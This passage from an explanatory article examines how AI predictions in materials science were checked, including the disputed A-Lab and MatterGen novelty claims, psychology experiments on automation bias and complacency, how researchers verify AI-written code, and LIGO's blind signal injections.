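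Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures. In the announcement, Merchant and Cubuk wrote that these matches showed GNoME's predictions of stable crystals "accurately reflect reality". The matches show that GNoME can find real materials. They equal about 0.2% of 381,000, but this percentage is not a success rate, because chemists had not tried to make most of the others. The matches also came from a database of materials that someone had made, so failed attempts were not counted. The scientific paper was more careful than the announcement and listed whether the crystals could be made among the open problems.

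### Seventeen days in a robotic laboratory

The A-Lab could have supplied some of the missing experimental evidence. Its team chose targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials, and cross-checked them against DeepMind's data, so the experiment did not directly test GNoME's 381,000 candidates. The targets had to be on the hull or within 10 meV per atom of it, stable in air, and marked in the database as theoretical.

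For each target, a program trained on published recipes suggested up to five sets of starting powders. Robots mixed the powders, held them at high temperature for four hours, ground up the product and measured its X-ray pattern. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program proposed a new recipe based on the laboratory's earlier data about which substances form during the reactions. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days.

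Most of the later trouble came from reading the X-ray patterns. The crystals in a powder point in all directions, so the separate spots a single crystal gives merge into a row of peaks, which carries less information. A neural network compared the peaks with simulated patterns for the target and for known compounds of the same elements. The team ran 100 variants of the network and used the share that agreed on an answer as the confidence score. A second program then did Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. People took over when the automatic fit was poor.

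The original paper claimed success for 41 of 58 targets, or 71%. The team made two more after people changed the procedure, bringing the total to 43.

### Known compounds in a new order

Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, began criticising the analysis on social media. He then joined Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton to examine all 43 products. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of them was a new material. The A-Lab had classed 36 as full successes, meaning that the target made up more than half of the product. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of these problems in 35 of them:

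| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted | 24 |
| Very poor fit to the X-ray pattern | 18 |
| Structure used for the fit differed from the prediction | 8 |
| Compound already reported | 3 |

The most common problem is that a well-known disordered compound can reappear in the Materials Project database as an ordered crystal that nobody has made. Two metals of similar size and charge often share the same positions in a crystal at random, which chemists call compositional disorder. A standard DFT calculation needs a definite atom at each position, so the database lists only ordered structures.

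For example, if the magnesium and nickel atoms in the A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄ had been in their predicted places, its X-ray diffraction pattern would have had a peak at about 21 degrees. There was no peak there. The pattern closely matched that of a crystal with magnesium and nickel atoms mixed at random, a type of material that chemists had studied for years.

For other compounds, the A-Lab's X-ray scans could not have shown whether the structure was ordered. The main sign of order in MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ would have been a peak at 9.3 degrees, but the scans started at 10 degrees. In MgTi₂NiO₆, the ordered and disordered forms have nearly identical X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues prefer the known disordered form as the simpler explanation, although they accept that very careful measurements might reveal order. Five more targets were related to the pigment Naples yellow, and chemists had reported disordered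 versions of them in the 1980s.

Other claims were doubtful because the proposed model fit the data poorly. The A-Lab's model of Ba₂ZrSnO₆ left several strong peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could account for all the obvious peaks with two known compounds and two of the starting materials, which suggests that the reaction had not finished. They argue that researchers claiming a new material must show that it explains the pattern better than known materials that might have formed from the same ingredients.

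They had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they do not call their own fits definitive. For many of the complicated phosphates, they suggested known alternatives without doing a full fit. The reanalysis is therefore stronger evidence that the A-Lab had not proved its claims than of what every powder contained.

Leeman and colleagues accept that the A-Lab probably made three compounds as predicted, which would be 5% of its targets. Other researchers had reported all three between 2021 and 2023, so they were not discoveries, but they still support the predictions.

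### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, answered Palgrave in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the results. According to Chemistry World (2024), he had "no doubt" that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defence of the robotics, but it does not justify the original title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, which claimed that the materials were new.

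*Nature* published an *Author Correction* in 2026, in which Szymanski and colleagues say they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform. They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had mistakenly included it in the training data. They also reanalysed the other 40 by hand, with outside reviewers assessing the work, and confirmed 36. The other four were inconclusive, so the success rate was 36 out of 57, or 63%. These are not the same 36 compounds that the A-Lab had originally classed as full successes. The title now refers to "inorganic materials", but a one-line summary in PubMed Central's copy of the corrected paper still credits the A-Lab with "41 novel compounds".

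The correction settles the question of novelty but not the disagreement about what counts as success. Szymanski and colleagues accept either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it, and say that in all 36 cases no satisfactory fit was possible without the target. Leeman and colleagues reject this standard because disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. A disordered product is reasonable evidence that the robots can make a compound of roughly the intended composition and structure, but it does not verify the prediction, because DFT had calculated the energy of the ordered crystal.

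### Checks that were available in 2023

Several standard checks could have caught these problems before publication, including a thorough search for earlier reports. To find new targets, the team chose compounds labelled "theoretical" in the Materials Project and removed compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a collection of published recipes. Many known compounds still got through, and in the corrected paper the team acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the standard catalogue of experimental structures, already listed many of the disordered versions.

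The team could also have measured which elements each product contained, as several chemical societies require for new materials. In a powder that is only half target material, this measurement averages over everything present, so it would have worked best on purer samples. An experienced crystallographer could have looked at every fit, as Richardson's group asks protein crystallographers to do, and would have noticed large unexplained peaks.

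The team published its X-ray patterns and structure files, so outsiders could challenge the results within weeks. But it published the patterns as graphs, so Palgrave and Schoop's group had to trace them to recover the numbers. Protein crystallographers had required depositors to supply usable data since 2008.

Other safeguards did not exist yet. No program could reliably do Rietveld refinement on unknown mixtures without supervision. Physicists had methods, some decades old, for calculating the energies of disordered crystals, but these took too much computation or were too limited for a large database. Chemists had also not agreed whether a new ratio of elements in a known structure makes a new material.

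The A-Lab's robots collected evidence from real powders, as verification requires. But its software compared that evidence with an ordered model of the target, so the check relied on the same assumption of order as the prediction it was supposed to test.

### MatterGen's showcase compound

A similar dispute followed MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystals with requested properties. Its developers knew about the problem of disorder when they published it in January 2025. To show that the model worked, they had one of its predicted compounds, TaCr₂O₆, made. They reported that the product was disordered, with one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms spread over the same positions.

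Juelsholt (2026) argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that MatterGen's material was already known as TaCrO₄. Chemists first reported TaCrO₄, which has equal numbers of tantalum and chromium atoms, in 1971 and solved its structure a year later. Its atoms have the same arrangement as those in MatterGen's material once one of the two structures is rotated by 90 degrees. The developers' novelty check missed this match even though TaCrO₄ was in the collection they checked against. Three ordered versions of TaCrO₄ were also in MatterGen's training data.

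Juelsholt also found an error in the X-ray analysis. The developers' model treated the atoms as perfectly still, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. After Juelsholt corrected this, tantalum made up 43% of the metal atoms, compared with 33% in the predicted compound and 50% in the known one. Juelsholt cautioned that the 43% figure could also be wrong, because the developers had not fully described their instrument, and suggested measuring the sample again.

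The paper calls the two compounds identical, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Nobody had reported a compound with the predicted ratio before, but it belongs to a series of tantalum-chromium oxides that chemists already knew. The case for calling it a useful discovery is also weak, because MatterGen's developers wanted a material that resists compression, and the known compound does this slightly better, at 181 gigapascals compared with 169.

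We cannot tell from one compound how often MatterGen makes this mistake. Juelsholt checked its other public predictions and found no other known compounds, apart from some iron oxides that the developers had themselves described as probably disordered. However, the developers had picked this compound to demonstrate their system, and peer review had not caught the motionless atoms. Juelsholt concludes that people must inspect each predicted compound before anyone calls it new, and that reviewers must check the details of its structure.

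### Better tests of the calculation, and plans for the rest

*Matbench Discovery* is a good public test of whether models can predict DFT stability. An early version was available in 2023, and DeepMind used it to evaluate GNoME. The version that Riebesell and colleagues published in 2025 gives each model about 215,000 hypothetical crystals, of which about 15% are stable according to DFT. The model has to pick out the stable ones before DFT has been used to move their atoms to the lowest-energy positions.

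The benchmark ranks models by how well they identify stable crystals as well as by their average error. One change to an older model reduced its average error from 0.138 to 0.113 eV per atom, but the share of its "stable" predictions that were right fell from 44% to 39%. In March 2025 the best model found 86% of the stable crystals, and 80% of the crystals it called stable were stable. Its F1 score, which combines the two rates and has a maximum of 1, was 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the best models in the benchmark's early version.

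A prediction counts as correct in this benchmark if it agrees with DFT. A perfect score would not show that a laboratory could make the crystals, and the test would not penalise a model for presenting a disordered compound as an ordered one. The answers are also public, so the benchmark lacks the protection of a blind test such as CASP.

Other proposals cover more of the research process. *Building Trustworthy AI for Materials Discovery* (Amirian, Dale and colleagues, 2025) scored 63 papers on seven qualities, including whether a model was transparent, handled noisy data and worked on unfamiliar cases. The median score was five out of seven. Such a checklist can encourage better reporting, but it assesses the model, so a team could score full marks and still misidentify the material it made.

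The A-Lab correction helped persuade another group to give verification a larger role in its plans. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a two-year plan for automated laboratories published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, makes verification a separate area of work with its own milestones. It also calls for laboratories to record the origin and quality of data when they measure it, and for companies to meet the same standards as public laboratories.

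Leeman and colleagues point out that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if people still have to analyse its products. Even without that delay, a laboratory that attempts 57 targets every 17 days would need about 300 years to try all of GNoME's 381,000 candidates.

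## What experiments show about people who monitor reliable machines

In the A-Lab, people took over the X-ray analysis when the software's fit was poor. Many automated systems divide the work this way, with the machine handling routine cases and a person stepping in when something looks wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this leaves people to watch for rare failures while taking away the practice they need to deal with them. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) extended her argument to automated laboratories. Psychologists have tested how well people do this job, but mostly with simulated cockpits and medical images, and they have hardly studied scientists.

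### Missing a fault and following bad advice

People who rely on a machine can make an error of omission, missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, or an error of commission, following its wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. A biologist who overlooks a misplaced loop because AlphaFold gave it a high score makes an error of omission. If she orders compounds to fit a predicted pocket that her own mutation experiments contradict, she makes an error of commission.

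Psychologists offer two main explanations for these errors, complacency and automation bias. Complacency means checking a machine less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant, so a complacent person errs without looking at the evidence. Automation bias is a tendency to side with the machine that may persist even after a person has looked. It is often hard to tell which one caused an error, because both lead to the same mistake.

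*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press.

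The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid followed these instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six, and 23% of them followed all six. The experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

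The students relied heavily on the aid even though they underrated it. When asked afterwards how often it was right, they guessed about 82% on average, but the true figure was 94%. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have predicted their behaviour poorly. The students with the aid also did better overall than those without it, with 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, because it helped them with ordinary events.

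The comparison of missed events is hard to interpret. Students without the aid had to find all 100 events themselves, about three every two minutes. Students with it had only six unannounced events to find, or one every eleven minutes, so they had much less reason to keep scanning the gauges. A gauge also returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, so a student who glanced at it every 20 seconds would have missed half of its unannounced abnormal readings, even if that was a sensible way to divide her attention.

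This excuse does not apply to the errors of commission, because the wrong instruction identified which gauge or map point to look at, and one glance would have shown the mistake. The students either did not look or looked and followed the aid anyway.

*Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, reports that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss unannounced events (errors of omission) and to follow wrong instructions (errors of commission). Teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, presumably because people remember to question an instruction more easily than they remember to look when nothing prompts them.

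### What makes people stop looking

The best-known experiment on complacency, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), had already suggested that people monitor a machine badly when its performance never varies. In the experiment, 40 people flew a simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the rest.

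After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people monitoring one with variable reliability. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey put detection at about a third of failures with constant reliability and about four-fifths with variable reliability. Some people in the constant-reliability group had a routine that missed many malfunctions, so high reliability cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps people settle into a habit when a machine behaves predictably, whether it performs well or badly.

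When participants had nothing else to do, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They missed failures only when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

Real automation fails much less often than the automation in most experiments. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, therefore tested people at more realistic levels of reliability, and checked whether they noticed a single failure over three sessions. As reliability rose, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Their monitoring also got worse as they gained experience with the system, and it was worst on the most mentally demanding displays.

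A single failure gives only one yes-or-no result per participant, which is weak evidence about any individual. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, the dissertation behind this work, found that people who reported more trust in automation monitored worse overall. This is a correlation, so they may have looked less because they trusted the system, or trusted it more because they had noticed fewer of its failures.

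Results can become more reliable even when users get worse at catching errors. Suppose a machine is wrong 10% of the time and its user catches 80% of the errors, so 2% of the results contain an uncaught error. If a better version is wrong 1% of the time and the user catches only 30% of the errors, the figure falls to 0.7%. The weaker monitoring is still a problem if the field counts on the user to catch 80% of errors, or if the rare errors that remain are the most damaging ones.

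### Rare targets

People also miss rare things when no machine is involved. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search pictures for a target. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

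The effect may be much stronger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players missed most of these rare items even though they found illegal items of some kind fairly often. A scientist who often catches a predictor's common mistakes could still overlook a rare one.

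Experts doing their usual work show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 100 mammograms into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. Half of these mammograms showed cancer, but adding them raised the overall cancer rate only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. All six readers in the session found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

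The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. In the session, the radiologists knew that they were taking a test and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic. That seems right, but people may also look more carefully when they know they are being tested. A clean comparison is hardly possible, because half of the session's cases had cancer and no clinic could match that rate among its patients.

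One likely cause is that people demand more evidence before they report something rare. The radiologists raised slightly fewer false alarms in the clinic (20%, compared with 27%), which fits this explanation, though the difference could be due to chance. If this explanation is right, the radiologists could still tell suspicious images from normal ones but needed stronger evidence to call an image suspicious.

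A higher threshold can be reasonable when errors are rare. Suppose a small mismatch with the experimental data appears in 50% of wrong predicted structures and 5% of right ones. If half of all predictions are wrong, a structure with the mismatch has a 91% chance of being wrong. If only 1% of predictions are wrong, the chance is about 9%, and a biologist who dismisses the mismatch will usually be right. But if she always dismisses it, she will also discard the evidence against half of the wrong structures.

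Inattention may matter too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. Other psychologists have suggested that searchers get used to answering "nothing there" and press the button before they can stop themselves. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect has been hard to reduce, which is one reason researchers have tried planting extra targets.

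### Doctors with an AI adviser

In medicine, researchers can test experts by giving them advice that the researchers know to be wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to rely on the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

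When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. Experience therefore reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it, and the most experienced group had only five radiologists. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how often the radiologists would have been right without one.

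Skill does not always protect people from a machine's mistakes. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) cites a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Six people is a small group, but the result is plausible. If the computer leaves a cancer unmarked, a reader who would have found it alone may miss it, while a weaker reader would have missed it anyway.

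Language models give reasons for their advice, which might make bad advice easier to spot or more persuasive. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group's advice was sound throughout, while the researchers had inserted errors into the other group's advice on three cases. The group with sound advice scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73%.

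The training evidently did not make the physicians immune to bad advice, but the comparison mixes two effects. On three cases, the second group received wrong advice and also lacked the good advice the first group had. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the gap came from the wrong advice.

Physicians can also ignore advice that would have helped them. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases either with GPT-4, a language model since surpassed by newer ones, or with their usual reference sources. The two groups scored almost the same, 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 working alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. If the physicians using GPT-4 had automation bias, it was too weak to make them accept answers that were often better than their own.

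### Lost skill and better screening

People who have worked with a machine may also do worse when it is taken away. Psychologists call this deskilling, and the most widely discussed evidence for it comes from a Polish study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 after it.

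The fall is too large to dismiss as chance, with a margin of error from about 2 to 10 percentage points. But nobody assigned the procedures to the two periods at random, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than without it in the first period, which suggests that something besides lost skill had changed. The 19 doctors were also very experienced, and three months seems a short time to lose an ability built over thousands of procedures. They may have kept the ability but searched less actively.

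Most randomised trials have found that doctors detect more growths during colonoscopies when the AI is switched on. In a 2023 review of 21 such trials with about 18,000 patients, Hassan and colleagues found that doctors detected at least one adenoma in 44% of colonoscopies with AI and 36% without it.

The strongest evidence that AI can improve screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read those with low scores, and two read those with the highest scores, on which the software had marked suspicious areas. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. False alarms were almost equally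 common in both groups.

MASAI also checked for cancers that the radiologists had missed. A missed cancer often grows enough for the woman or her doctor to notice it before the next screening. Cancers found between screenings were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) than in the control group (1.76). This matters because a radiologist reading alone might easily overlook a cancer in an image that the software has rated low-risk.

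Part of the benefit may come from how the trial used the software. The software sorted the mammograms so that cancers were less rare in one small group, and the trial assigned a second reader to that group. In Dratsch's experiment, the supposed AI only gave the radiologists an answer.

The trials are consistent with the experiments on bias. Skitka's students also did better overall with an aid, even though they missed more of the events it failed to announce. A screening trial measures results across everyone screened, so it can show a clear benefit even if radiologists accept some of the software's mistakes that they would have avoided on their own. To learn whether people still catch the machine's errors, researchers have to look separately at the cases it got wrong.

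### When seldom looking is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that most research on complacency had not shown that operators were complacent. If a machine rarely fails, an operator with other work to do should rarely look at it. She will then miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. Calling her complacent blames her for the result. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

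Suppose a researcher uses an AI system to write data-analysis programs. A thorough check takes an hour and finds any error, and an error she doesn't catch wastes 50 hours of later work. Checking saves time if more than one program in 50 is wrong. If only one in 100 is wrong, she would spend 100 hours on checks to save 50, so she does better by never checking, although she will miss every error.

Now suppose the programs calculate drug doses, and missing an error is as bad as losing 5,000 hours. Checking is then worthwhile if at least one program in 5,000 is wrong, and a researcher who never checked when one in 100 was wrong would be badly complacent. An experimenter who counted only missed errors would get the same result for both researchers.

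To show complacency, a study therefore has to establish that people look at the machine less often than they should. This means recording how often they look, not just what they miss, and working out how often they should look. The right frequency depends on how often the machine fails, how much time and attention each look takes, and how much harm a missed failure does.

Few studies do all of this, but Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) came close. Engineering students ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers recorded which readings the students opened before accepting a diagnosis and compared these with the readings needed to confirm it. Students who had seen the aid fail during training checked more of the necessary readings, but still not all of them. Moray could reply that this standard was too strict, because fully confirming every diagnosis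 may not have been worth the time.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses the objection more directly. It assigns a penalty to each way a person can divide attention in a flight simulation and calculates which has the lowest. When the model was applied to earlier data, people using constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it in a way that carried a higher penalty than other people's monitoring. This is some evidence of real complacency, but it depends on the penalties the model assumes. The model's best strategy is also the same however reliable the automation is, whereas Moray and Inagaki's argument depends on reliability making a difference.

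The optimal strategy is also difficult to follow outside a laboratory, because the researcher in the example needs to know whether one program in 100 is wrong or one in ten. If she has stopped checking, she cannot find out, and she will not notice if a new version of the system is worse.

### Scientists are not pilots

Scientists usually have more time than pilots, which should help them. Students in Skitka's simulator had ten seconds to respond to a gauge, while a biologist can study a predicted structure for weeks. The extra time should help most with the problem seen in the aviation results, where people missed failures because they were busy with something else. It should help less with rare targets, which searchers miss even when they can look at each picture for as long as they want. Scientists also have competing demands on their attention, though over weeks instead of seconds.

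There is some evidence that having to answer for one's decisions also helps. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A scientist who expects a hostile referee may check more carefully for the same reason.

Critics can help only if they look at the evidence themselves. Chemists challenged the A-Lab's claims within weeks because the team had published its X-ray patterns. The first wrong structure of MsbA went uncorrected for five years, partly because nobody outside the laboratory could recalculate its map. Co-authors and referees may each assume that someone else has checked, and the result for two-person crews suggests that adding people is not enough.

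The most important difference is probably how much time and effort a check takes. Skitka's students could check the aid with a glance, so it is hard to defend their failure to do so. A biologist who skips a six-month experiment may have considered carefully whether it was worth doing, and the cockpit studies don't show that she decided wrongly. These studies are more relevant to the quick checks that scientists can do at their desks, such as looking at the density map around a loop or reading the confidence scores for a pocket. Crystallographers who deposit structures without looking at clear density, as apparently happened with the 20 proteinase K structures, resemble the students who did not look at the gauge.

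### How researchers say they check AI's work

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), the largest study of researchers' own habits, analysed 527 written accounts from a 2025 survey, mostly of researchers at American universities. Each person described one recent coding task they had used AI for and how they decided whether the result was acceptable.

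Of the respondents, 52.8% said they had run the code. Others read through the code, inspected its output or looked at the graphs it produced. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, which run a program on cases with known answers, and 2% (about ten people) said someone else had reviewed the code.

A program can run without crashing and still give the wrong answer. An AI-written script that treats missing temperature readings as zeros, for example, will still produce an average and a tidy graph. A researcher might notice that the average is too low if she knows roughly what to expect. O'Brien and colleagues point out that scientists often write code to explore data or simulate things they cannot observe, so they may not know what to expect.

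The researchers also rated how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the code. Their confidence was not reliably related to the checks they described. It was more closely related to how capable they thought the tool was and how well they thought they could have managed without it. Requarth describes a similar gap among estate agents, who were swayed by false asking prices as much as students were but mostly denied it.

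Less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than themselves, and experienced programmers trusted themselves more, but both groups reported much the same checks. In this respect the researchers were like Skitka's students, who followed their aid despite doubting it. da Silva and colleagues cite surveys of researchers in general by the publisher Wiley, in which the share using AI rose from 45% to 62% between 2024 and 2025, while the share concerned about invented information rose from 51% to 64%. These figures do not show whether the worried researchers check more.

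O'Brien and colleagues probably missed some of the checks that people did, because they counted a check only if the account mentioned it explicitly, and people who gave short answers might have left some out. They also treated "I tested it" as running the code unless the writer referred to a formal set of tests. On the other hand, people may have chosen an episode that showed them in a good light, and the survey recruited partly through scientific programming groups, whose members may be more careful than most.

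The study also cannot show complacency in Moray and Inagaki's sense. O'Brien and colleagues did not see the code, so they do not know how often it was wrong or whether the checks would have caught the errors. They also did not measure how much a mistake would have mattered. A quick look may be enough for a graph that a researcher will use only once, but not for a calculation that a published conclusion depends on.

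In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) had 15 people, mostly doctoral students, think aloud while they used AI to find and summarise papers. The participants found it hard to decide which statements to check, because the tools sounded equally confident about everything. They developed their own ways of compensating, which often made the work more tiring, and they easily lost trust in the tools.

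These participants do not sound complacent, but they were talking to an observer for 60 to 90 minutes, which would make most people more careful. Many had also learned to do research before such tools were common. The tools made enough visible mistakes to keep them suspicious, so the study provides little evidence of how they would treat a system that had been right the last 500 times.

Requarth notes that nobody has yet followed scientists using AI in their own field over time to see whether it changes their thinking without their noticing. A study of complacency would need a similar design. It would have to record which predictions the scientists checked as the system improved, and get independent results for a sample of those they didn't check.

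## Planting false signals to test whether anyone is still looking

One way to test whether people still notice something rare is to plant a fake example and see whether they report it. In 2010 a few physicists secretly added a fake signal to the data of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, and their colleagues spent six months analysing it. Many airports do something similar by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

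### The Big Dog

Gravitational waves are ripples in space that spread out when very dense objects, such as black holes, spiral together and merge. LIGO's detectors in Washington State and Louisiana each use lasers to compare the lengths of two 4-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes those lengths by far less than the width of a proton. By 2010 nobody had detected a wave directly, and the first discovery might well rest on a single event that nobody could repeat.

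LIGO and its European partner Virgo had therefore agreed to test themselves with blind injections. A team of three to five people could secretly nudge the detectors' mirrors to imitate a wave once, several times or never, and they recorded what they had done in a sealed envelope. Everyone else knew that any signal might be fake. The injections were "only blind by convention", in the words of a LIGO document, because the nudges left traces in data channels that the analysts had promised not to open.

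At 2:40 a.m. on 16 September 2010, an automatic alert woke Jonah Kanner, then a graduate student. He later described the episode in Nautilus with his colleague Alan Weinstein. Kanner saw a loud "chirp", the rising frequency that physicists expected from a merger. Nine people discussed it by phone for half an hour, then directed robotic telescopes to look for a matching flash of light, but the telescopes found none. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the physicists called it the Big Dog.

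The analysts had to estimate how often noise alone would produce such a signal. They shifted one detector's data by more than the time a wave takes to travel between the sites, so that any match between the detectors had to be a coincidence. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that 100 shifts showed only that such a coincidence would happen less than once in 23 years. The analysts then tried every multiple of five seconds on four months of data, which gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of observation. They found five coincidences at least as strong as the Big Dog, or one every 40,000 years. Since they had searched six categories of signal, any of which could have produced a false alarm, they divided the 40,000 years by six and got a rate of about one in 7,000 years.

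All five coincidences paired the Big Dog in one detector with noise in the other. When the analysts left out the eight seconds around the signal, no coincidence was as strong. Analysts who leave the signal out are assuming that it is real, but if it is real, keeping it in exaggerates the noise. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, says that he knows of no right answer to this problem and that physicists can only report both figures.

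The collaborations wrote a paper about the signal. After long arguments over the title, they settled on claiming "evidence" for a direct detection, which was more cautious than announcing a discovery. On 14 March 2011, some 300 members met in California, another 100 joined by video, and they voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. They would have submitted the paper as it stood if the envelope had been empty. Then Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, opened the envelope and told them the signal was fake.

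### What the drill exposed

The analysts found the planted signal, but their reading of it differed from what the injection team had intended because the injection itself contained errors. They thought the signal came from two black holes near Canis Major, whereas the team had meant to imitate a black hole and a neutron star in another part of the sky. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, the team had used old software with an outdated model of the wave and a reversed sign in one detector. Once the analysts allowed for both errors, they recovered the right values, so anyone who had only compared their first answer with the intended one would have wrongly blamed them for the difference.

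The drill also forced hundreds of physicists to agree for the first time on how much evidence a discovery needed. When a real signal arrived in September 2015, they reused the 2010 checklist. Kanner and Weinstein credit the drill for their colleagues' calm. That is plausible, but nobody can know how the physicists would have behaved without it.

In an earlier drill, the injection team happened to plant a signal while the ground near the Louisiana detector was shaking, and a data-quality filter discarded that stretch of data. The analysts intended to search the discarded data for strong signals, but *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that they learned about the planted signal before they had done so. The drill therefore could not show whether they would have found it on their own.

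### Why the practice changed

LIGO made no blind injections in the first observing run of its upgraded detectors, which began in 2015. Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Validating gravitational-wave detections* that LIGO had no plans for more. Its staff still inject signals openly to test the equipment and software.

The drawbacks of the blind version probably contributed to this. Katsavounidis (2021), in *LIGO-Virgo “firedrills”*, considers the drills very helpful but says they took much of people's time and delayed publications. The drills also used other astronomers' telescopes. A flash from a merger may fade quickly, so LIGO now wants its partners to respond within minutes, and they might respond more slowly if some alerts were fake. Once real signals began to arrive regularly, they also gave the analysts the practice that the fakes had provided.

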